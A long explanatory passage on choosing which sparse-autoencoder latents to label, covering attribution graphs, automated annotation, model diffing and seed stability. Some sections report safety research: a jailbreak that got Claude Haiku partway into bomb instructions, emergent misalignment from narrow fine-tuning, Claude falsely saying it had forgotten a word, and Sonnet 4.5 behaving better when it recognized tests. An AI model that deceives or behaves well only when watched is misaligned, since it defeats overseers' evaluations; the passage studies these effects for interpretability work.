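A random sample can be biased if the list it is drawn from leaves out some latents. Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 latents that were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 that were active less than once in a million, together 11 percent of the dictionary. Suppose 70 percent of the remaining latents were explainable. The share for the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 62 percent, if none of the excluded latents were explainable, to 73 percent, if all of them were. Labeling more of the remaining latents would not narrow that range.

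It makes sense to leave out dead latents because they have no excerpts to label, and they would make up roughly 650 of 1,000 latents sampled from the full list of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. But which latents count as dead depends on how much text the team uses, so two teams could study the same dictionary and draw from different lists. A latent that is active once in ten million tokens has about an 80 percent chance of never being active in SAEBench's 2 million tokens, but would be active about ten times in 100 million.

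Some filters remove live latents as well as dead ones. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an average GPT-4o score over 100 latents drawn uniformly at random from a pool that had passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts. The average applies only to that pool, and a stricter filter could raise or lower it without any change to the dictionary.

It is hard to say in general whether such filters make a dictionary look better or worse. Smith and colleagues found that less frequent latents tend to be easier to explain, so dropping them could make it look worse. But the very rarest latents give the explainer few examples and may have poor labels, in which case dropping them makes it look better. The frequency-weighted share hardly changes either way, because rare latents carry almost no weight in it. For the same reason, a good weighted score is weak evidence that any particular rare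 latent is well labeled.

A random sample is unlikely to include a particular latent that someone is looking for. A sample of 1,000 from 30 million has a 1 in 30,000 chance of including it. An auditor who knows that 70 percent of a dictionary is explainable can reasonably expect most labels to be worth reading, but still needs another way to decide which latents to label.

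## Labeling only the latents in one behavior's circuit

A prompt activates only a small part of a model's dictionary of latents, and only some of the active latents have much effect on the answer. On one view, these are the only latents worth labeling if the goal is to explain that answer. For example, Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, traced this answer to 1,182 latents in a dictionary of about 2.5 million.

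Labeling latents after finding them in a circuit may also produce better labels. A label written in advance describes the text on which a latent is usually active, which may not be what matters on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan's name, but they still counted it among the latents that represent him when they studied a prompt about the sport he plays. An advance label would probably have been about synergy, and a researcher who relied on it might have overlooked the latent.

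An earlier version of this approach used SAE latents. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues estimated how much each latent contributed to a behavior, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and kept only the large contributors. They also trained a classifier to recognize professions from biographies, using data in which profession and gender always went together. People then inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit, without needing labels for any others, and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. This made the classifier rely on gender much less.

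### From a prompt to a graph

An attribution graph starts from a model, a prompt and one output token to explain. Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLP layers with the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. This produces a rough copy of the model. For an 18-layer research model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts.

They therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error node, which is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at the values the original model computed. They do the same for the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations. On that prompt, the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original.

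With these parts frozen, the rule for transcoder latents, activation times a fixed weight, still applies when attention is included. For a source latent s and a later target latent t, the edge between them is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt. The weight w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, including routes through the frozen attention heads but not through other latents. If the source has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, the edge contributes 2. The sum of all the edges into a latent is the number that determines whether it is active and how strongly.

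The graph has a node for each active latent at each token, and nodes for the prompt tokens, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edges with one backward pass for each target node, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active latents. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

### Deciding which latents to keep

A person cannot read a graph of that size, so the next step is pruning. Direct edges to the output are a poor guide to importance because a latent may act through a chain of others. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, then A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

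B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A latent's score is its influence on the likely output tokens, weighted by how probable each of them is. By default, the method keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence, and then prunes the edges more lightly. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and the graph explains about 20 percent less of the behavior.

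The threshold largely determines how many labels a researcher needs. For one prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 95 percent left 236 nodes, the default left 55 and a threshold of 70 percent left 27. As the threshold dropped, the graph's completeness, roughly the share of the input to its important nodes that the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues describe their default as an arbitrary compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable.

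They also checked whether latents with high influence matter in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off every latent in turn and measured how much the output changed. Influence predicted the change better than the latent's activation or its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of latents, the first's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second of switching off the first. These results are good evidence for using influence to decide which latents to read first, although there are plenty of exceptions.

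### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known attribution graph explains the same kind of answer in a larger model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the ending of a similar sentence in training.

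After pruning the graph, the researchers read the remaining latents and sorted them into supernodes, which are groups of latents that play a similar role on the prompt. One of the Texas latents responds to text about law and government in the state, but that distinction doesn't matter for this question, so they put it in a "Texas" supernode with the others. They labeled some late-layer latents by the words they make more likely and grouped them into supernodes such as "say a capital" and "say Austin".

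In the finished graph, the Dallas latents activate the Texas latents, and the word "capital" activates the "say a capital" latents. Both paths lead to the "say Austin" latents. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before testing them. They then forced the activations in one supernode to negative values and recorded the effect on the others and on the answer. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led Haiku to give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland in place of the Texas ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

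The swap tests a label more strictly than asking a second model to match the label to excerpts. If the "Texas" group had represented large cities instead, there would be no reason for the swap to produce the capital of California. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence than some of the other results. When researchers hold attention fixed, the direct effects of one latent on another nearly have to agree with the graph, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights.

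The finding also holds in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model. In a 2025 review of the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations report that on a similar prompt, the model first activates Texas latents and then "say Austin" latents, again with shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

### Labeling by hand

To label a latent in a graph, a researcher looks at excerpts on which it is active, the output tokens it makes more likely, and the latents it connects to. How latents are grouped also depends on the prompt. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering latents with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but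 no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

Analyzing a graph is slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours. Confirming that picture with experiments takes longer.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. This is an expert judgment, since they give no measurements. It seems to conflict with Transluce's finding that automated neuron labels scored higher than an expert's, but Transluce's expert had only excerpts to work from, while a researcher reading a graph can also see the prompt and what each latent affects. When Anthropic's team relied on excerpts alone, it mislabeled some arithmetic latents. Ameisen and colleagues also say that even imperfect labels were enough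 to reveal significant structure.

People outside Anthropic can skip some of this work. Neuronpedia lets anyone generate a graph for Gemma 2 2B in a few seconds, and displays an automated label when the user points at a latent. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that the site's older labels often failed for latents that predict the next token. One latent was labeled "citation numbers", although the token after its strongest activation was always "8". The new method shows the explainer the tokens that come next and those the latent makes more likely, and it labeled this latent "say 8". Neuronpedia ran the method in advance on layers 16 to 25 of one set of transcoders, so people who explore circuits on the site are partly using labels from a full-coverage run.

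### Automating the reading

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to label each latent in pruned attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. For each label, they gave the model five excerpts on which the latent is active and lists of the tokens the latent promotes and suppresses.

The same model then groups the labeled latents in three phases. It first receives the 50 most influential latents and proposes named groups, called supernodes. It then goes through the rest in batches of 50, adding each latent to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group. In the last phase, it merges groups with the same meaning, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced latents. The instructions call for separate groups for latents that represent a concept and latents that make the studied model output it, and discourage groups for punctuation and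 grammar.

Labeling the latents in one behavior's circuit costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 latents and about 60 cents for one with around 585, or roughly a tenth of a cent per latent. That is far less than an hour or two of a researcher's time costs, though a team that studied enough behaviors would spend more than if it had labeled the whole dictionary once. The five-cent graphs are pruned more heavily than Anthropic's default, keeping only the latents that account for about 40 percent of the influence on the output.

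To test whether so little was enough, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of them, the pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two others, the graph contained latents for that step but the pipeline did not group them, and the last graph had no such latents. The right answer became less likely when they switched off the intermediate supernode and more likely when they doubled its activation. This is a strong result, but on a task where researchers already knew what to look for.

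The comparison with human work used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In one test, a model reads a description of a supernode and picks which one of ten latent labels belongs to a member of it. In the other, it picks which five of ten excerpts activate members of the supernode.

| Supernodes | Picking the latent | Picking the excerpts | Latents grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
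| Automated, top 50 latents | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Automated, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | – |

The automated groups are about as good as the human ones on the excerpt test. Their large lead on the other test probably overstates their quality, for two reasons. First, GPT-5 mini forms groups by comparing labels, and the test checks whether the labels in a group go together, which favors the pipeline. A person may group latents with different labels because they do the same job on that prompt, and would lose points for it. Second, the wrong answers in the test come from latents that the annotator left ungrouped. People grouped only about 34 latents per graph, so some of the ones they left out might have fit a group well. When the pipeline has sorted every latent, the leftovers are mostly irrelevant and easier to rule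 out.

The pipeline also ignores much of what human readers use, including each latent's layer, its token and its connections to other latents. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the steps that earlier studies had found.

### Grouping latents by what they do

Two other methods group latents by their behavior on a set of related prompts. The first, described by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, works on MLP neurons, so it needs no dictionary. For each neuron on each prompt, ADAG computes an attribution profile with two parts:

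input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to word j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector that represents token i, and yⱼ is the model's score for word j as the next token. The first part estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second part estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each candidate answer.

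Ordinary excerpts may not contain this information. Arora and colleagues studied random neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that, after the first three layers, the eight tokens before an activation explained it less and less well. A label based on the words near the highlighted token could miss what activated the neuron.

ADAG treats two neurons as similar only if both parts of their profiles are similar. It combines the two similarity scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. Using the harmonic mean helps separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. A standard clustering algorithm then splits the neurons into however many groups the researchers choose.

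ADAG labels each group much as Transluce labeled neurons, by keeping the candidate label with the best simulation score, but its simulator predicts the profile instead of the activations. Arora and colleagues compared these labels with a human expert's on eight hand-made supernodes from Llama's version of the Dallas circuit. The expert's labels had an average correlation of 0.779 on the input side and 0.648 on the output side, compared with 0.774 and 0.812 for the automated labels.

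The automated labels had an advantage because each was the best of 20 attempts. The comparison covered one expert and one circuit, so the near-tie on inputs is weak evidence about other cases. Some groups also had much larger gaps than the averages suggest. For "say Austin", the group closest to the answer, the expert's input label scored 0.665 and the automated one 0.437. The bigger difference on outputs is more convincing and makes sense, since few people can easily estimate from a list of numbers how a group of neurons changes the odds of several words.

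Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt, discovered by other researchers, in which a hurried user, annoyed by earlier "ridiculous" advice, asks Llama about leftover pills. Llama sometimes tells the user to take them all at once. The team traced circuits for about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Llama gave harmful advice in 28 percent of its replies to the original prompt. The rate rose to 88 percent when they switched off a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills", and to 90 percent when they doubled the activity of a group that responds to "ridiculous". Steering made the replies less coherent in both cases. Still, by labeling only 20 groups, the researchers could guess which words affected Llama's caution and then test those guesses directly.

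The second method, probe prompting, runs a few variations of the original prompt and records how each latent responds. Birardi and Paulo give the example of a latent that is active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt. On the variations, it is active on "is", "the" and "as". These words share only their position just before the word "capital", so the method names the latent "Say (capital)". Someone who saw only the original prompt might label it as a latent for the word "is". An LLM writes the variations, but fixed rules sort and name the latents, so a researcher can trace why each one ended up in its group.

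On the Dallas graph, the rules put 458 of the 1,182 latents into eight supernodes. An existing human annotation had put 21 latents into five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo compared the two groupings with a swap test. For each of the other 49 states, they suppressed the latents for that state, activated those for Texas, and checked whether Gemma changed its answer to Austin. The swap worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. It never worked with random latents. With latents chosen by influence alone, it worked for at most six states, even with about 100 latents per swap.

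That last figure casts some doubt on the idea that researchers can use a graph's influence scores to find the latents that matter. Many influential latents have a routine role, such as indicating that the text is a statement of fact, and changing them does not switch the model from one U.S. state to another. The labels helped separate these latents from the ones that carry the answer. The human result also stands out because it used so few latents for Texas, although the automatic method had picked the latents for the other state in both cases.

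The automatic groups redirected the answer in 73 percent of swaps across all pairs of states, 42 percent of swaps between companies' products, and only 19 percent of swaps between paintings.

### What a graph leaves out

All of these methods depend on the graph containing the latents that matter, and sometimes it does not. The simplest reason is that an attribution graph includes only active latents, so it can leave out ones that the prompt suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin (an invented name) plays, and it apologized that it could not find such a person. The graph for that prompt included a group of "can't answer" latents that seem to be active by default when a user asks Haiku a question. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, latents for familiar people and known answers suppressed that group, and Haiku said "Basketball".

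Haiku answers the second question partly because some latents are inactive. An ordinary graph for "Basketball" would omit them, so a researcher who labeled everything in it would still miss this part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing the two prompts and looking at latents that were active on at least one of them. To do this, they first had to choose a suitable second prompt.

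The same limitation affected their study of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Haiku decoded a disguised request for bomb-making instructions and began to answer before stopping. The graphs showed how Haiku produced the words but not why its refusal latents did not activate in time. Advance labels could help here, because a researcher could search the dictionary for refusal latents and check which ones did not activate.

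Attribution graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns, because the method treats them as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answered B. The graph traces this answer mainly to a latent that responds to tokens after "(B)", which explains how Haiku produced the letter but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Attention had already brought the correct option to the final token, and the graph doesn't show why. The team looked further and found three "correct answer" latents, whose role it confirmed by experiment. Researchers have since proposed ways to include attention in the graphs.

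Error nodes are a third gap, because they stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and nobody can label them. In one test, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had activated the refusal latents. Transcoders reproduce unusual text less well, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write that kind of text. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

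A graph also explains the model's behavior on only one prompt. In their review of the field, Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. The set of latents worth labeling can change even when the same question is asked in another language. When Anthropic's team asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 latents in the shared multilingual groups were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

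Also, a behavior does not always have a single latent. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Each latent covered some of the contexts, and the latents became more specific as the transcoder grew. A researcher who labeled the circuit for one prompt would therefore describe only part of how Haiku comes to say "during". ADAG and probe prompting reduce this problem by using many related prompts, but someone still has to decide which prompts belong together.

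Because annotation is cheap, researchers can start without a behavior in mind. Patel and colleagues collected 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, each cut off before a word that Gemma predicted correctly but without much confidence. They annotated the graph for each passage automatically, which would have cost about $50 at five cents each. GPT-5.4 then rated the graphs for signs of interesting computation, such as a hidden intermediate step or several answers competing at once. The researchers read the ten graphs this process selected and found two interesting.

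In one example, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Many of the active latents were about rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They take this as a sign that Gemma was planning ahead. In the other example, Gemma was predicting which Academy Award a film had won, and the graph had separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other categories.

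Two findings from 1,000 graphs may justify the search, but no one read the 990 graphs that the judge rejected, so the number of findings it missed is unknown. The search also still depended on the choice of prompts. It used ordinary Wikipedia sentences instead of a hand-picked question, and these are unlikely to bring out a behavior that a model shows only in rare circumstances.

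## Ranking latents before paying to label them

An attribution graph ranks latents by their influence on one answer, but many questions about a model go beyond one answer, such as what a round of training changed or which latents respond to insecure code. A team can investigate these without labeling the whole dictionary by scoring every latent, sorting by score and labeling only the top ones. The scores come from activations or weights, so scoring two million latents takes little more compute than running some text through the model.

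### Contrasting two sets of prompts

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents, too many to look through for ones that matter to safety. To find those, they mainly wrote a prompt about a concept and looked at the latents most active on a particular token. The five latents most active on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" responded to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

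Ranking latents by activation strength often works poorly, because the most active ones may respond to punctuation, syntax or details of the wording. The researchers therefore used several prompts about the same concept and kept only the latents that were active on all of them. They also dropped any latent that was active on negative prompts, which lacked the concept. They found the latents for ghosts and for AI that escapes human control this way, using four questions to Claude about itself and, as the negative prompt, one about the weather.

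This kind of search can turn up latents that an auditor would probably miss by searching a list of labels for "deception". When the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, it said it had, which is impossible while the word is still in the conversation. One of the latents active just before that reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers raised it to twice its usual maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget.

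Templeton and colleagues also found latents for biological weapons, secrecy, and people who bide their time while hiding their strength. They describe these latents as plausibly useful for safety but say they have not shown that any of them are useful.

Contrast reduces the amount of reading, but a lot remains. In a June 2026 research note, Anthropic reported that even a brief transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them "boring" ones that track syntax or word choice. For the system card, the report published with Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents, but they still found it unwieldy to study transcripts this way. They have since tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before splitting them into latents.

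### Contrasting a model before and after training

The same subtraction works between two versions of a model, an approach known as model diffing. Its best-known use concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on something narrow, such as bad car-repair advice, makes a model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. To find out why, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents. For each latent i they computed

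Δᵢ = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before)

The averages covered every token outside the system message in 44 prompts chosen because they can bring out misaligned answers. One is a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers averaged Δᵢ over nine models, each fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers in a different field, and ranked the latents by the result.

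They kept the top 1,000 latents and, before labeling any, steered GPT-4o with each one by adding the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. They measured how often the answers became misaligned, then adjusted the steering strength for the most promising latents so that no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent. Ten latents remained, and the team interpreted them using manual reading and labels from OpenAI's o3 model.

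| Rank by increase in activation | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|
| 10 | toxic persona |
| 31 | sarcasm/satire |
| 55 | sarcasm in fiction |
| 89 | sarcastic advice |
| 249 | understatement |
| 269 | scathing review |
| 274 | conflict in fiction |
| 340 | "what not to do" |
| 401 | misc. fiction/narration |
| 573 | first person narrative |

The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect. The passages of ordinary text that activate it most are mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also activates on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the nasty ones because they make bad advice more likely.

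Labeling only the 100 latents whose activation changed most would have found four of these ten, and the latent that changed most was not among the ten. Change in activation was enough to narrow 2.1 million latents to 1,000, but finding the ones that mattered took a second test of what each latent does.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open models but read the labels before steering. They compared each model fine-tuned on harmful advice with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes caused merely by training on text about medicine or law. They then took the 200 latents that had increased most in each field and read their labels, which came from Neuronpedia or GPT-5-mini. Most of these latents had nothing to do with alignment and responded to particular tokens,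 conversation structure or prompt layout.

Using the labels, the researchers picked 126 candidates across the four models, such as latents for jailbreaks, manipulation and mockery. Steering with 25 of them, or 20 percent, produced misaligned answers. A latent's position in the ranking did not predict how well steering with it worked, but its label helped. At their best steering strengths, latents chosen by label produced coherent misaligned answers 2.2 to 4.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.20 percent for random latents from the same top 200.

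Choosing latents by label can miss important ones, as the OpenAI table shows. Few people looking for the source of malicious behavior would pick the latents labeled "misc. fiction/narration" or "first person narrative", yet both were among the ten that most strongly controlled it. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook latents whose labels do not sound relevant. Steering all 1,000 candidates first avoids this problem, but it requires a behavior that the team can measure automatically.

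### Finding a change nobody has noticed

OpenAI's researchers already knew that their models were misaligned and had prompts that showed it. An auditor may have neither that knowledge nor the prompts, so Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. Someone who labeled only those 100 of the 2.1 million latents could therefore have found the warning signs without the prompts, but would have needed some test of behavior to confirm what the latents did.

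Once found, a single latent can also give early warning of misalignment. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were malicious or wrong, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active, but the model still scored zero on the team's test for misaligned answers. The score rose as the share of bad examples increased.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. The fine-tuning was brief and used narrow data, so the bad behavior was likely to be among the largest changes inside the model. Ordinary training after pretraining is longer and changes many things at once, so an auditor would have to read many more latents to find each one that mattered.

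Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, compares the internals of different versions of the model in this more realistic setting. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the company found that representations of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. This result, which came from reading a few latents, is worrying because some of the model's good behavior in tests may have depended on recognizing them as tests.

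An ordinary SAE can only show changes in latents it already has. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary Anthropic report by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes a way around this, which is to train the dictionary further as the model changes and then look at which latents moved. Anthropic researchers have also extended diffing to separately developed models. They compare this to an editor using a change tracker instead of rereading a whole encyclopedia. They add that the method cannot tell whether a latent found in only one model reflects a deliberate choice by the developer or an accident of the training data.

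Labeling latents may not be the cheapest way to describe how two models differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE method, which relabels only the latents whose activation frequency differs most, with language models that describe the differences directly. As the title indicates, the simpler approach was competitive. Latents are still useful when a team also wants to steer the model, which a written description does not allow.

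### Choosing the latent that best predicts a category

If a team has examples sorted into two categories, it can look for the latent that best separates them. Templeton and colleagues did this with a small set of secure and vulnerable code samples and found a latent for security vulnerabilities. When they set that latent to five times its maximum activation, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug.

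The method had a much broader trial in the work of Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, who used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. They ran every text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the latents active on its last token. Each latent's score was the difference between its average activation on the two categories:

scoreᵢ = |average of fᵢ on "yes" texts − average of fᵢ on "no" texts|

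They kept the 128 highest-scoring latents for each dataset, tested how well each one alone predicted the answer, and had GPT-4o label the best one. Only one of the dictionary's roughly 131,000 latents needed a label for each dataset.

The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen "yes" text a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many of the best latents made sense. For example, the best latent for classifying whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women, which are as useful for this as references to men.

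Some labels did not match what their latents predicted. The best latent for recognizing places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, so it almost certainly responds to Italian things, but GPT-4o labeled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". The prediction score exposed this error, which could have gone unnoticed in a catalog because nothing in the label suggests Italy.

In other cases the label was plausible but the prediction was misleading. The best latent for identifying headlines from the Obama years, with an AUC of 0.782, responded to strings of numbers. A latent that separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82 was active mostly on punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space, so the latent was detecting a flaw in the data rather than how AI writes.

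A good label and a high score don't guarantee that a latent covers the whole concept. The latent that best matched texts containing the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

Kantamneni and colleagues doubt that the dictionary was necessary for these discoveries. Logistic regression, a standard classifier trained directly on the model's activations, also found the punctuation problem. The researchers had first noticed mistakes in a well-known grammar dataset through a latent, but logistic regression found those too. The dictionary is still practical because its directions may already have labels and examples, and it can separate several clues that one classifier would blend together.

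### A test of seed stability on a protein model

Ranking latents by contrast or prediction requires choosing a question first. A third kind of score depends only on the latent itself, so a team could compute it once and use it for every purpose. One candidate is stability, meaning whether a latent reappears in dictionaries trained with different random seeds. Such dictionaries share only some of their latents, and the shared ones tend to have better labels, so it seems reasonable to label those first.

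*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on Boltz-1, a protein-structure model. It ran an intruder test, the odd-one-out task from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, on 141 latents from a dictionary of 2,048. In each trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than a person, chose among five short stretches of protein with some residues (positions in the amino-acid chain) highlighted. Each latent had at least 24 trials, and 17 of the 141 passed, meaning the judge chose correctly at least 50 percent of the time.

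The researchers judged every latent to see what a filter would have kept. To measure stability, they matched each latent with its closest counterparts in two dictionaries trained from other seeds and averaged the similarity of the decoder directions. A latent counted as stable if this average was at least 0.5. They also tried residue precision, the share of a latent's active residues that are its most common amino acid. This measure needs only one dictionary, and a latent active only on tryptophan scores 1.

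| Filter | Latents judged | Passing latents found | Judged per find | Functional-site detectors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 141 | 17 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Residue precision of at least 0.5 | 25 | 14 | 1.8 | 4 |

Filtering by stability made the search 4.4 times as efficient. The judge's cost per find fell further, from $1.69 to $0.33, because the judge wrote shorter answers about simple latents. But the filter discarded eight of the 17 passing latents, including four of the five that detect functional sites in proteins. Three of those four respond to residues that bind a zinc atom, and the fourth responds to a histidine in the catalytic site of kinases, a large family of enzymes. The one it kept detects lysines and arginines at binding sites.

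Biologists would probably want those four more than a tryptophan detector. The kinase latent was active on nine of the 23 relevant sites in the data, and a position where it was active was 114 times as likely to be such a site as a randomly chosen histidine. A fourth zinc latent narrowly failed the intruder test, and the stability filter would have removed it too.

### Why stability favored simple patterns

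Of the 17 passing latents, seven are graded detectors, which are strongly active on an amino acid in some places and weakly active in many others. The other ten are active on an amino acid almost exclusively in particular contexts. The filter kept six of the seven graded detectors and three of the ten context-specific ones.

A wider look at the same layer suggests why. Eighteen amino acids had more than one latent mainly devoted to them, and for each one, the latent that covered the largest share of the amino acid was stable. Only 29 of the other 78 latents for those amino acids were stable. Every training run seems to learn a broad detector for each common pattern, probably because it helps reconstruct so many activations. The runs then differ in how they divide up the rarer contexts.

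The other dictionaries could have represented zinc sites but spread them over several latents. To test this, the researchers checked whether groups of latents in different dictionaries together covered the same directions. They found less overlap for the zinc and kinase latents than for simple amino-acid detectors. They did not find the missing patterns in another form in the other dictionaries, though they tried only one way of grouping latents.

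The judge also favored simple patterns. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3 percent of trials, compared with 34.3 percent for the judge, and 16 of the 17 passing latents would also have passed under that rule. When the odd one out had the same most common amino acid as the others, the judge did no better than guessing. Its instructions to consider amino acid identity before anything more complex may have made this worse.

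So residue precision may have beaten stability mainly because it measures what the judge was responding to, and a judge that accounted for context might have favored a different filter. The researchers also came up with this measure after noticing the judge's habit on these same latents, so it needs a test on new ones. They raise this doubt themselves.

In a separate check of the labels, another call to the same model described each passing latent, and the researchers compared the descriptions with databases of known protein sites and with predicted structures. All the claims about amino acids held up. Claims about context, such as "at a zinc-binding site", held up for nine of the ten context-specific latents but for only two of the six graded ones that could be tested. The filter had therefore mostly discarded the latents with the most informative correct labels.

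The savings are also uncertain. Only 17 latents passed, so the 95 percent interval for the 4.4-fold gain runs from 2.2 to 8.5. An earlier comparison, which matched stable and unstable latents for activation frequency, had found no benefit. The team then chose a lower band of frequencies where other evidence suggested that stability would help. The figures also leave out the cost of training two more dictionaries, which would probably exceed the $28.76 spent on judging all 141 latents. For the full dictionary, the researchers estimate $420 without the filter and $43 with it, so at that size the filter could save more than the extra training costs.

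### Matching the ranking to the purpose

Stability predicted well whether a latent would pass the test, but poorly whether it detected a functional site. It kept only one of the five functional-site detectors, compared with eight of the 12 other passing latents. A team interested in the typical latent could accept that loss for a 4.4-fold saving, but a team searching for new biology could not. The saving is safe only if the score is high for the particular latents a team needs, not just for interpretable latents on average.

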